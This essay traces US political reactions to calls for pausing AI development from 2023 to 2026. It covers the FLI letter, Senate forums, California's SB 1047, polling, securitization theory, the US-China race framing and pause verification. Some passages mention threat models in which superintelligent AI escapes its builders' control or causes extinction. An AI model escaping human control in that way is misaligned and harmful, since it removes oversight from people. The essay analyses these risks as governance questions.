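The Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), reached the press on March 29, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. It first called on AI labs to pause for six months, in a way outsiders could verify, and to use the time to write shared safety rules that independent experts would audit. If the labs didn't stop quickly, governments should "institute a moratorium." The letter did not mention Congress, a party or a bill.

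The letter eventually collected 31,810 signatures. Besides Bengio, Russell and Musk, the signers included Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Andrew Yang, who had run for the Democratic presidential nomination in 2020 and later left the party.

Axios' *AI's great "pause" debate* (2023) reported that the letter was dividing AI's critics as well as the industry. The first work cited in the letter's footnotes was a well-known paper on the dangers of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. Within days, the four objected that the letter focused on imagined future minds and neglected the harm companies were already doing. Democrats who worried about biased algorithms tended to listen to researchers like these, so the pause lost some likely allies on the left almost immediately.

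### First answers from Congress

Members of Congress did not split along party lines when reporters asked them about the letter. Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota, the top Republican on the Senate's AI caucus, feared that the United States would stop for six months while China carried on, according to Fox News' *Elon Musk, tech leaders call for major halt to AI systems*. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, also thought that adversaries would keep going. But JD Vance, then a Republican senator from Ohio and later Donald Trump's vice president, said he was "inclined to agree" with Musk and Wozniak about being cautious. Michael Bennet, a Colorado Democrat, also wanted caution. Brian Mast, a Florida Republican, gave the clearest support, telling Fox News that he agreed with Musk about putting on the brakes.

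Neither Vance nor Mast followed up with a bill for a pause. TechTarget's *Effort to pause AI development lands with thud in Washington* accurately described the response that week, and the effort did no better over the next two months.

On May 16, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Josh Hawley of Missouri, its senior Republican, asked the witnesses whether the labs should pause for six months. Altman preferred audits and safety tests to what he called a "calendar-clock pause." Christina Montgomery of IBM doubted that a pause was practical. The third witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, had signed the letter, but according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* he supported it "spiritually, not literally." He wanted companies to hold back the mass release of new systems until they had shown them to be safe, but was less sure about stopping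 training.

The firmest refusals came from Democrats. Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, who chaired the hearing, called a moratorium "sticking our head in the sand" because adversaries were moving ahead. *Senate Hearing 118-037* records Cory Booker of New Jersey saying, "There will be no pause." One reason he gave was that no body existed to enforce one, which is an odd objection because Congress can create such a body. But Marcus, who had signed the letter published seven weeks earlier, agreed with Booker that a pause was unrealistic and said he had signed to draw attention to the problem.

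The second public statement asked for much less. On May 30 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a single sentence that put the risk of extinction from AI on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* lists the AI pioneers Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton among the signatories, but also Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who run three of the leading labs. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, also signed.

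The sentence contained no policy, which is presumably why people racing to build the technology could sign it. It made the fear of extinction more respectable than the March letter had. It also let politicians share that fear without supporting a halt.

### Nine forums and a roadmap

The day after Altman testified, Chuck Schumer of New York, the Senate Democratic leader, met in his office with Rounds, Republican Todd Young of Indiana and Democrat Martin Heinrich of New Mexico. The four were soon meeting almost every week, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Threat Unites Bipartisan Senate Group Helmed by Schumer*. In the fall they held nine "AI Insight Forums" for their colleagues, with more than 150 invited experts. Musk, Altman, Bill Gates, Mark Zuckerberg and the president of the AFL-CIO attended the first.

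Advocates of a halt were also invited. Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who founded the Future of Life Institute and organized the March letter, spoke at the second forum, on innovation. He told the Washington Examiner that he tried to raise superintelligence, but another speaker advised leaving it out (*Organizer of AI 'pause' letter warns Congress is not moving fast enough*). Asked what Congress should do, he suggested an agency to set safety standards and a requirement that companies prove their products safe. That requirement could stop a dangerous system if regulators set the standard high, but it differs from the six-month pause the letter requested.

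At the eighth forum, on December 6, which covered "doomsday scenarios," senators heard the full demand for a halt. Malo Bourgon runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that has studied the dangers of advanced AI since the 2000s. Bourgon (2023), in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, told them that human extinction was the most likely result of building smarter-than-human AI before anyone knew how to control it. He asked the United States to lead a coalition of countries that would commit not to build such AI, or let anyone else build it, until scientists broadly agreed it was safe. Members would deny advanced chips to nonmembers. He also listed smaller steps Congress could take immediately, such as creating a registry of advanced chips and supporting research on how to verify what a computing cluster is doing.

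The other panelists disagreed about how serious the danger was. In *Senator Schumer Closing Statement*, Schumer (2023) named four points on which he thought everyone could agree, and Bourgon's proposed coalition was not one of them. The four points were that AI can do both good and harm, that open-source developers can help with safety, that companies need enforceable guardrails, and that the government should fund research on alignment, or how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

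Schumer could have written a Democratic position on AI, but a law needed Republican votes, so he looked for proposals that nobody at his meetings would oppose. The meetings always included people who built AI or invested in it, so his search for consensus excluded an unusual demand like a pause.

In May 2024 the four senators, as the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, published a 31-page roadmap. They wanted the government to spend at least $32 billion a year on non-defense AI innovation as soon as possible. On safety, they encouraged companies to test their systems and not to release any that failed industry standards, and they asked committees to work out when testing before release should be compulsory. They also suggested banning the use of AI for social scoring, and asked committees to better define AI that matches humans in every area and estimate its risk. IAPP's *U.S. Senate AI working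 group releases roadmap* found "minimal calls for explicit guardrails." The roadmap did not include a moratorium. A month later the Future of Life Institute, which had called for one in 2023, published detailed proposals for implementing the roadmap.

### Licenses, reports and 89 recommendations

Blumenthal and Hawley, who had heard Altman together, went further than Schumer's group. The framework they announced in September 2023 would require companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, to get a license from an independent oversight body (AGORA, *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, 2023). To get one, a company would need programs for managing risk, testing models before release, governing its data and reporting accidents. People harmed by AI could sue, and export controls would keep advanced models and hardware from China and Russia.

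The licensing plan was the closest thing to a pause that senior members of both parties proposed in these two years, because a regulator could stop a model by refusing to license it. But a company with the required programs could keep training larger systems indefinitely. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed bill by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023), but Congress never enacted one.

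President Joe Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023, which did not need Congress's approval, mostly gave instructions to federal agencies. Its main requirement for the labs was that any company training a model with more than 10^26 operations, more than any known model had used at the time, report its plans and safety test results to the government. Companies that reported could continue training. The next president could revoke the order, and Trump did so on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

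In February 2024 the Republican speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, set up an AI task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats. Its chairs were Obernolte, who had rejected the pause, and Lieu, who had signed the statement on extinction. Its December 2024 report had 253 pages and 89 recommendations, according to *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report* (Iyer and Hendrix, 2024). The members favored a "flexible sectoral regulatory framework," in which existing agencies each handle AI in their own field, according to Fox News' *House AI task force says 'unreasonable' to expect immediate congressional action*. *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI* (Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2025) describes the report's guidance as focused on the global race for leadership in AI.

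Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, told NOTUS that the House's bipartisan AI task force was "a really fun experience" and that all 24 members had stood behind its recommendations. They could agree partly because they didn't ask anyone to stop doing anything, and their unanimity did not outlast Trump's return to office.

### California's SB 1047

Congress never voted on any of these proposals as a whole. The California legislature voted on a serious AI safety bill. Democrats held the governor's office and large majorities in both houses, so the bill tested what they would do when Republicans could not block it.

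Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco who later ran for Nancy Pelosi's seat in Congress, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final version covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 operations, the same computing threshold as in Biden's order. It could also apply to a developer that spent over $10 million adapting such a model.

Before training began, a developer would have to protect the model against theft, write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down completely. Before releasing it, the developer would have to assess whether it could cause or enable a "critical harm," meaning mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, for example through a biological weapon or an attack on the power grid. The developer could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained. From 2026 an outside auditor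 would check compliance every year. Developers would have 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general, and whistleblowers would have legal protection.

SB 1047 was a set of safety rules, not a pause. It might have kept one dangerous model off the market without holding back the others. One of its sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organized the statement on extinction.

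The state Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 in May. Google, Meta, OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz then opposed it, as did prominent AI scientists such as Fei-Fei Li, Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun. They argued that it would drive companies out of California, that Congress should make such rules, and that developers who publish their models for anyone to download cannot shut down other people's copies.

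In August Wiener accepted amendments, several of them proposed by Anthropic. He dropped a planned state agency for frontier models and the criminal penalties for lying to it. He also limited the attorney general's power to seek fines before any harm occurred. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Hinton, Bengio, Russell and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported the bill, and Musk joined them late in the debate. At the end of August both houses passed the amended version by roughly three to one.

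By then, some of the state's best-known Democrats opposed the bill. Eight of California's Democrats in the U.S. House wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom asking him to veto it if it reached him: Zoe Lofgren, Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa. Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, had complained that the bill focused on hypothetical catastrophes and neglected present problems such as deepfakes and discrimination. Her district is in Silicon Valley, but her complaint was close to what Bender and Gebru, both critics of the industry, had said about the March letter.

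Pelosi opposed even the limited regulation in the bill, which she called "well-intentioned but ill informed." Yet Representative Seth Magaziner of Rhode Island told NOTUS that when he arrived in Congress in 2023 and asked what she still hoped to accomplish, she said AI was the most important issue Congress would face.

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. In his veto message, he wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security," because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in risky settings and imposed strict standards on even the basic functions of large models. He also noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Newsom agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and announced that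 Li and other experts would help him develop better rules.

Taken at face value, his first reason supports a broader law, which the companies had not asked for. His remark about the 50 companies is easier to connect to the veto. The legislature could have overridden the veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, but it had not overridden any governor in more than forty years and did not try.

The split was mostly between levels of government. Democratic legislators in Sacramento voted for the bill in large numbers, while the governor and senior Democrats in Washington opposed it, so Republicans did not have to act to stop it. State legislators could vote yes knowing that someone else would take responsibility for the result. That responsibility fell to Newsom, who was widely seen as a future presidential candidate and needed the industry's taxes and perhaps its donations.

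### Two platforms and similar voters

Both national parties also published their platforms in the summer of 2024. In a few lines on AI, the Republicans promised to repeal Biden's "dangerous" executive order, which they said hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas." In its place they supported AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing." The much longer Democratic platform defended Biden's record, including the order, and promised to manage AI's risks while keeping the United States ahead in the technology.

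In 2024, the parties disagreed about an executive order on AI whose strongest requirement for the labs was that they file reports. Neither party's platform mentioned a pause, even to reject it.

Republican and Democratic voters hardly differed on AI. The polls from 2023 are now dated, since they were taken before politicians had given people much reason to take sides. In April, YouGov asked more than 20,000 American adults about a six-month pause, and 69 percent supported it. The research group Rethink Priorities, using different wording that month, estimated support at 51 percent and opposition at 25 percent. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in May, 61 percent of respondents said AI could threaten humanity's future, with 70 percent of Trump's 2020 voters and 60 percent of Biden's saying so. In a July YouGov survey for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favors regulation, 78 percent of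 Republicans and 75 percent of Democrats thought AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence.

The 18-point gap between the two April polls suggests that people held these views loosely. Polls on SB 1047 differed more starkly. The AI Policy Institute found strong support for the bill among Californians, while the state's Chamber of Commerce, whose poll described the bill less favorably, found more opposition than support. When Gallup asked Americans each month to name the country's most important problem, almost nobody mentioned AI.

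### Insider lobbying or missing votes

One explanation for the parties' silence is the advocates' own strategy. Advocates wrote to labs and briefed senators, and the bills they backed let development continue. Nobody campaigned seriously to put a pause into a party's platform or to defeat candidates who opposed it. A few activists protested outside the labs' offices under the name PauseAI. The Nuclear Freeze campaign, by contrast, had spent two years in town meetings before Kennedy and Hatfield introduced their resolution.

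Advocates did sometimes soften their demands before Congress. Tegmark's proposals were milder than his letter, and Marcus backed away from the pause under questioning. But Bourgon explicitly asked senators of both parties for an international halt, and they wrote a roadmap instead. Asking senators more boldly would probably not have changed the result. It is impossible to tell from 2023 and 2024 whether organizing voters would have, because hardly anyone tried.

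The other explanation is that the parties didn't expect support for a pause to win votes. This fits the polls better. A party gains from an issue when it can distinguish itself from its rival, but both parties' supporters felt much the same about this one and rarely considered it when voting. The explanation also fits the politicians' careers, since Vance could sympathize with the letter in 2023 and run on a platform of faster AI development in 2024 without anyone making him explain the change.

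The lack of votes to be won cannot fully explain this, though. Politicians mostly ignore subjects that win no votes, but Schumer held nine forums on AI, and eight members of Congress opposed a state bill. They evidently thought that restraint would drive away companies and donors or let China gain ground. Since voters would not reward restraint, even a modest loss of this kind was enough to deter them.

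Advocates lobbied committees and forums partly because these were open to them and neither party was offering anything better. Siding with one party would also have annoyed the other. The drawback of this strategy became clear in September 2024, when supporters of SB 1047 could send Newsom letters from famous scientists, actors and more than a hundred employees of AI companies, but could not point to a group of voters who would remember his decision.

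## 2025 and 2026: a race with China or a threat to everyone

In 2023, members of Congress from both parties answered the call for a pause by saying that China would keep developing AI. In 2025, Donald Trump's administration made that argument the starting point of American AI policy. Supporters of a halt kept arguing that advanced AI endangers everyone, whoever builds it. Both sides described a threat to survival, but they disagreed about what it was and whom it threatened, and most of their policy disagreements follow from that.

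### How a danger becomes a security issue

Political scientists call this kind of argument securitization. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde developed the theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). They argue that a danger becomes a security issue only when a speaker, usually someone with authority, declares that it threatens the existence of something valuable. The speaker then asks an audience to accept a measure that ordinary politics would not permit, such as secrecy, emergency spending or a ban.

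If a president declares an emergency and the audience doesn't believe it, Buzan and his co-authors call the declaration only a "securitizing move," an attempt to securitize the issue. Critics have complained that the theory leaves unclear who the audience is and how much agreement is needed. This matters for AI because voters, Congress and the government in Beijing may all have to accept a pause, and an argument that persuades one of them can put off another.

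In *Macrosecuritisation and Security Constellations* (2009), Buzan and Wæver later extended the theory to claims about threats that organize the fears of many countries at once, as during the Cold War. In some of these claims, such as warnings about nuclear war and climate change, the thing under threat is all of humanity.

Nathan Sears, in *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure* (2023), asked why governments so rarely act on such warnings. His answer centers on the great powers, which have the means to act but can't be forced to. When they are rivals, each government finds it easier to convince its people that the nation is in danger than that humanity is, so a technology that threatens everyone looks like one the nation must have.

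The 1946 attempt to control the atomic bomb fits this well. The United States proposed an international authority over atomic energy but would give up its own bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Either order would have left one side exposed, and the plan failed. The later dispute over whether a nuclear freeze or reductions should come first was similar.

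Governments have done more to limit some other dangers, banning biological weapons in 1972 and agreeing in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. But President Nixon had already given up American biological weapons, partly because his advisers thought them of little military use, and chemical companies could sell substitutes for the ozone-destroying gases. AI has great military and commercial value and no substitute. The biological weapons treaty also had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it for years.

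The race frame and the catastrophe frame both have the structure that Buzan and his co-authors described:

| | Race frame | Catastrophe frame |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | The president, cabinet officials, some heads of AI companies | Scientists, nonprofits, the UN secretary-general, some heads of AI companies |
| Thing threatened | The United States and its allies | Humanity |
| Source of the threat | A Chinese lead in AI | AI that its builders can't control |
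| Audience | American voters, Congress, allied governments | The public, and above all the governments in Washington and Beijing |
| Exceptional measure | Fast-tracked data centers, pressure on states not to regulate, export controls | A halt, limits on computing power, international inspections |

Some heads of AI companies appear in both columns, which has made it easier for critics to doubt their sincerity.

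### From Paris to the General Assembly

American officials talked about an AI race with China long before Trump returned to office. In November 2024 a bipartisan commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to build AI that matches or exceeds humans. But when the Biden administration talked about leading in AI, it usually talked about managing the risks too. Vice President JD Vance dropped the talk of managing risk at a summit in Paris on February 11, 2025. The summit was part of a series that began in Britain in 2023 with a meeting about AI safety.

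Vance told the leaders that he had come to talk about AI opportunity instead. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and that buying technology from authoritarian regimes would chain their countries to an "authoritarian master," plainly meaning China. The United States then declined to sign the summit's declaration.

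Three months later, the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat asked Vance whether the government could pause if AI became dangerous. Vance, less sure of himself this time, said he didn't know. He wondered whether Americans would find themselves "all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." if America paused and China did not. His answer illustrates the race frame because Vance, who had sympathized with the 2023 letter, did not deny that a pause might be desirable but doubted that the country could survive one.

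In July 2025 the White House published its AI strategy, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. It opens with the claim that the United States is in "a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence." Several of its more than 90 actions set aside ordinary procedure, as securitization theory would predict. The plan called for faster environmental review of data centers and for opening federal land to them. It also called for agencies to consider whether a state's AI rules were burdensome before giving it AI funding.

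The plan addresses some dangers by calling for more research on how AI systems work and how to control them, and for government testing of frontier models for national security risks. But these are ways to win the race safely, and nothing in the plan would make a developer stop.

By September 2026 Trump was putting the case more bluntly, saying "Whoever Wins AI, Wins" (Bolt, 2026, *President Trump Isn't Buying the AI Doomsday Talk*). On September 22 he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026) reports his claim that the people now saying AI will "kill us all" were the same people who had predicted death from global warming. *Trump at UN* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that he also said he would not "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the Industrial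 Revolution," and that law enforcement could rein in the industry if necessary.

If AI development is a race whose winner keeps the prize, time matters most, and a pause gives the rival more of it. Anyone who asks for a pause is then asking the country to lose, whatever their reasons. Truthdig's opinion piece *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) similarly argues that once administration officials treat technological primacy as a security imperative, they can call slowing down dangerous. Calling supporters of restraint "globalist" goes further, because it implies that they serve someone other than Americans.

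Whether this argument works depends on what the race is for, and Trump's officials have used "race" to describe two different contests. The Action Plan mostly describes a contest for markets, in which the country with the largest AI industry sets the world's standards. Losing six months in that contest would be expensive, but a country could recover. A pause looks like surrender only in the second contest, where the race leads to a system so powerful that whoever has it first can dominate everyone else.

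Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman pointed out in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that this second assumption is also an argument against racing, because the race becomes more dangerous as the advantage at stake becomes more decisive. A system that could overpower China's army could also escape the control of the Americans who built it. A Chinese government that expected such a system would have strong reason to attack or sabotage the project before it was finished.

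Trump has also weakened the argument that the United States is in a close race with China. He told the UN that the country was leading China "by a lot." If so, it could presumably give up some of that lead to be more cautious. In December 2025 he agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200, a powerful AI chip, to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. Supporters argued that the sales would keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. They may be right, but a government that believed a few months could decide the country's survival would be unlikely to sell its rival the equipment. So far his administration has used the race more to oppose restraint at home than to limit exports.

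In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh questioned whether there was such a race. He found little evidence that China's government was rushing toward superintelligence in the way American speakers supposed, and warned that talk of a race could start one. That is a reasonable reading of Chinese policy up to early 2025, which put more weight on spreading AI through the economy than on superintelligence. That policy is weaker evidence of what Beijing would do if it came to share Washington's view of superintelligence.

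### What a threat to everyone would call for

UN Secretary-General António Guterres had spoken less than an hour before Trump. He called on governments to "advance the conditions for the responsible pacing of AI," Borenstein reported. He had the support of a new brief from a UN scientific panel, which warned of a slight but real chance of catastrophic and irreversible harm. The next day the Security Council took up the subject. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI went to New York to ask for the kind of oversight Trump had just rejected, according to Roytburg (2026) in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*.

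"Responsible pacing" commits nobody to much, and others who see AI as a threat to everyone have asked for far more. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argued that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. They wanted a treaty to stop its development worldwide, and accepted that governments might have to bomb a data center to enforce it.

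Two months later, Aaron Scher and colleagues at the same institute drafted such a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold at which President Biden had required companies to report them. Members would register their AI chips and move them to places inspectors could monitor. The treaty would also forbid some research, because better methods let developers get the same abilities from less computing power, so a cap on computing power alone would become less effective each year.

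A ban on research is an exceptional measure, and it makes sense only to someone who thinks the chance of disaster is substantial. Supporters of a halt are poorly placed to persuade people of that. In the account given by Buzan and his co-authors, a securitizing move depends on the speaker's authority, and none of these speakers can give an order to a large country. Scientists have expertise, but they disagree with one another. Guterres was giving his farewell address. The company heads have more influence, but they are still building the technology they warn about, so listeners can take the warning for advertising or for an attempt to shut out smaller competitors. Trump also attacked the speakers, comparing them with people whose earlier warnings, he said, had come to nothing, and offered no argument about the technology itself.

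Trump also made the demand harder to state. RTL Today's *'Globalist scheme'* (2026) reported his announcement at the UN that the American government would replace the term "artificial intelligence," which he thought undersold the technology, with "super intelligence." Under that usage, a ban on superintelligence sounds like a ban on all AI, including today's chatbots.

### Chips, sabotage and a telephone line

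Someone can believe both that China is a dangerous rival and that neither country can control the AI it is building, and several policies appeal to people who hold either view.

Export controls are the clearest case of a policy both camps can support. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China. People who see AI as a race support this because it slows the rival, while those who fear catastrophe can support it because it keeps dangerous computing power in fewer hands. The Action Plan also proposed that officials explore chips that report their own location, as a way to catch smugglers. Inspectors enforcing a pause would also need to know where chips are.

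In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang combined the frames in a more alarming way. They expected rival governments to see any attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to their survival and to sabotage it, first with cyberattacks and if necessary with strikes on data centers. They called this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It could slow the development of superintelligence without a treaty, but only if spies recognized a dangerous project in time and the country under attack did not retaliate.

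A few politicians, including Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, have also argued for restraint in terms of national security. Some of Trump's allies rejected his version of the race with China. Oliphant (2026), in *As Washington freaks out over AI, Trump declares full speed ahead*, described Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon joining Senator Bernie Sanders to urge a slowdown.

A deal between the United States and China would best address both concerns, since it would protect humanity without giving either country an advantage. Two days after his UN speech, Trump hosted Chinese President Xi Jinping in Washington. According to the White House account in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), they agreed to set up a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and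 a separate channel for communicating about incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments confirmed the incident channel. It found no major breakthroughs at the summit but quoted analysts who thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

The administration cared enough about the channel that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent concentrated on it in the talks before the summit. But Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained what kind of incident would justify using it or what each government would have to tell the other. Neither leader promised to limit or delay anything.

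Some people likened the channel to the Cold War "red telephone." Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed a treaty against most nuclear tests that August. The crisis probably caused both, so this history gives little reason to expect an AI hotline to lead to a treaty. It does show that governments can work together on a shared danger while remaining rivals. For supporters of a pause, the summit's most useful result may be a small concession by the president. He had called AI warnings a hoax on Tuesday, but by the end of the week he had agreed that AI incidents could be serious enough for an emergency line to Beijing.

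### What voters would give up

In September 2026, Politico polled Americans about both the threat from AI and the race with China. The polling firm Public First ran the survey online from September 13 to 15, during the same burst of alarm that Oliphant described. Sixty-three percent of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind to reduce that risk, and Trump's voters in particular wanted to keep the lead, according to the summary in Goddard (2026), *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*.

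The Russian state news agency Sputnik gave a fuller breakdown in *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026). It reported that 17 percent of respondents thought the destruction of humanity by AI almost certain, 46 percent called the risk large or moderate, 15 percent saw a small risk and 7 percent saw none. Sputnik has an interest in gloomy news about America, but its first two figures add up to 63 percent, which matches Politico's total.

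Two other questions in the poll are more informative about a pause:

| Choice offered | For restraint | For going on |
|---|---|---|
| Pause work on more advanced systems because today's are advanced enough, or continue because of the benefits | 48% | 31% |
| Accept the United States falling behind other countries to make AI safer, or accept the risk in order to lead | 43% | 37% |

Restraint leads by 17 points when respondents weigh it against the benefits of AI, and by 6 points when they weigh it against falling behind other countries. The two questions differ in several ways, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the mention of other countries. But the smaller lead is what a supporter of the race frame would hope to see. Restraint is still ahead, though, and has more support than the politicians who dismissed a pause in 2023 would probably have guessed.

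Polls find much larger majorities for caution when respondents don't have to accept falling behind China. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported that eight in ten voters in a December 2025 Fox News poll preferred a careful approach to AI, while two in ten wanted rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. The question named China, but respondents could choose care without agreeing to fall behind. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not to stop it. A campaign for a pause therefore can't count everyone who favors caution as a supporter.

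Which frame persuades people also depends on what they fear. In a Quinnipiac poll in late September 2026, 73 percent worried that AI might threaten human survival. But Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, observed that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Wanting one's own country to have the best AI is easier to reconcile with fear of AI in the wrong hands than with fear of the AI itself.

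Republican voters had not fully taken up Trump's position. *Trump and AI* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters on September 15 and 16, asked what they prioritized most in AI. Safety came first for 80 percent of Democrats, 77 percent of independents and 73 percent of Republicans. Only 40 percent of Republicans approved of Trump's handling of AI policy and 42 percent had no opinion of it, while 77 percent approved of his work as president. More than a quarter of Republicans thought he put safety first himself. John Zaller's account of party cues would predict this pattern if most Republicans had not yet heard where Trump stood. On the same account, the gap between the parties should widen as they find out, and competition with China gives Republicans a reason to follow him even if they do not think AI is safe.

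An experiment could separate the effect of the race frame from everything else in these polls, but few have been run. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran one in June 2018 and published it in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). They gave some of their 2,000 American respondents one of three short texts on an AI arms race with China, which appealed to national interest, the risk of war or common humanity. A control group read none of them. Everyone then rated two statements, one for more military spending on AI and the other for cooperating with China even at the expense of some American advantage. The texts made only modest differences, and answers to the two statements were almost uncorrelated (−0.05). Many people evidently saw no conflict between keeping up with China and cooperating with it.

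That result is eight years old, and the study had no question about a pause. If it still holds, voters' fear of China is less of an obstacle to a mutual pause than to a pause by the United States alone. As reported, the Politico poll did not include the option of a pause that China would also have to observe.

### "A pause helps China"

The objection that a pause would help China succeeds only if China would keep going while the United States stopped, China would catch up or pull ahead before the pause ended, and a Chinese lead would be worse than the danger of both countries racing. Supporters of a pause have answered each of these claims.

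The usual answer to the claim that China would keep going is a mutual pause, with checks that both sides comply. Randall Forsberg proposed this approach to the arms race in 1980, and it is the basis of the treaty that Scher and his colleagues drafted. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance. Some rely on security features inside chips, others on monitoring devices attached to them, and others on people, including interviews with staff and protection for whistleblowers. A government that wanted to cheat would have to defeat several at once.

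This answer depends on both governments letting inspectors near their most valuable computers, and on the methods being ready in time, though several still need development. It also depends on dangerous training continuing to need large, visible clusters of chips, and on both countries wanting the deal, since verification cannot persuade a government that would rather win the race.

Suppose a government values winning the race at *W*, a halt by both sides at *S* and a catastrophe at −*D*, and believes that racing leads to catastrophe with probability *p*. If its rival has already stopped, racing on is worthwhile only if (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD* is greater than *S*, or equivalently if *p* is less than (*W* − *S*)/(*W* + *D*). With invented values of 100 for *W*, 50 for *S* and 1,000 for *D*, the limit is about 4.5 percent, so a government that thought the risk was higher would want the deal.

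A government that puts the danger below that limit will race whatever its rival does. If both sides reason this way and both end up worse off, game theorists call it a prisoner's dilemma. A government that puts the danger above the limit would rather stop, provided it can trust the other to stop as well. Katzke and Futerman call that a trust dilemma, and verification can solve it. Two Anthropic employees who work on AI development had just put the chance that AI destroys humanity within ten years at 10 percent, according to Sputnik. Trump evidently puts it near zero. Much of the disagreement about China is therefore about how dangerous AI is, and someone who thinks the risk is tiny has no reason to support a pause just because inspectors can count chips.

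David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, and his co-authors proposed enforcing the pause through hardware. Factories would produce chips that can run finished AI models but are of little use for training new ones. Training a large model means adjusting its internal numbers over and over, with thousands of chips exchanging results at high speed. Running a finished model requires much less communication between chips, so designers can leave out the high-speed connections. People could keep using AI and companies could keep selling it, and inspectors would not have to determine whether a data center was training a model or running one.

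The proposal assumes that governments can find or retire the millions of ordinary AI chips already in use, and that every advanced chip factory takes part. Only a few companies can make such chips or the machines that print them, which makes participation easier to secure, but China is building its own supply. Running a model has also become part of training it. Developers now improve models partly by having them attempt huge numbers of problems and learn from the results, and the attempts are generated by running the model. Someone with many inference-only chips and a small hidden stock of ordinary ones might therefore still make progress, though more slowly.

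Amodei accepts more of the objection, holding that a pause would have to be truly global to work. Until that is possible, he thinks democracies should pace their own development and slow China's, mainly by denying it chips. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he described the resulting lead as a buffer that democracies could use to build powerful AI more carefully. This approach addresses the fear that China would catch up, and it needs no agreement with Beijing.

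Amodei's plan depends on the United States keeping a lead over China and on someone using that lead to slow down. To preserve the lead, export controls have to keep working even though smugglers, Chinese chip makers and an American president who wants the revenue all weaken them. American companies are also racing one another, and a longer lead over China does not by itself make any of them slow down. Congress would have to require a slowdown, or the companies would have to agree to one, which antitrust law makes awkward. Amodei's company is one of the competitors, and his plan allows it to keep building.

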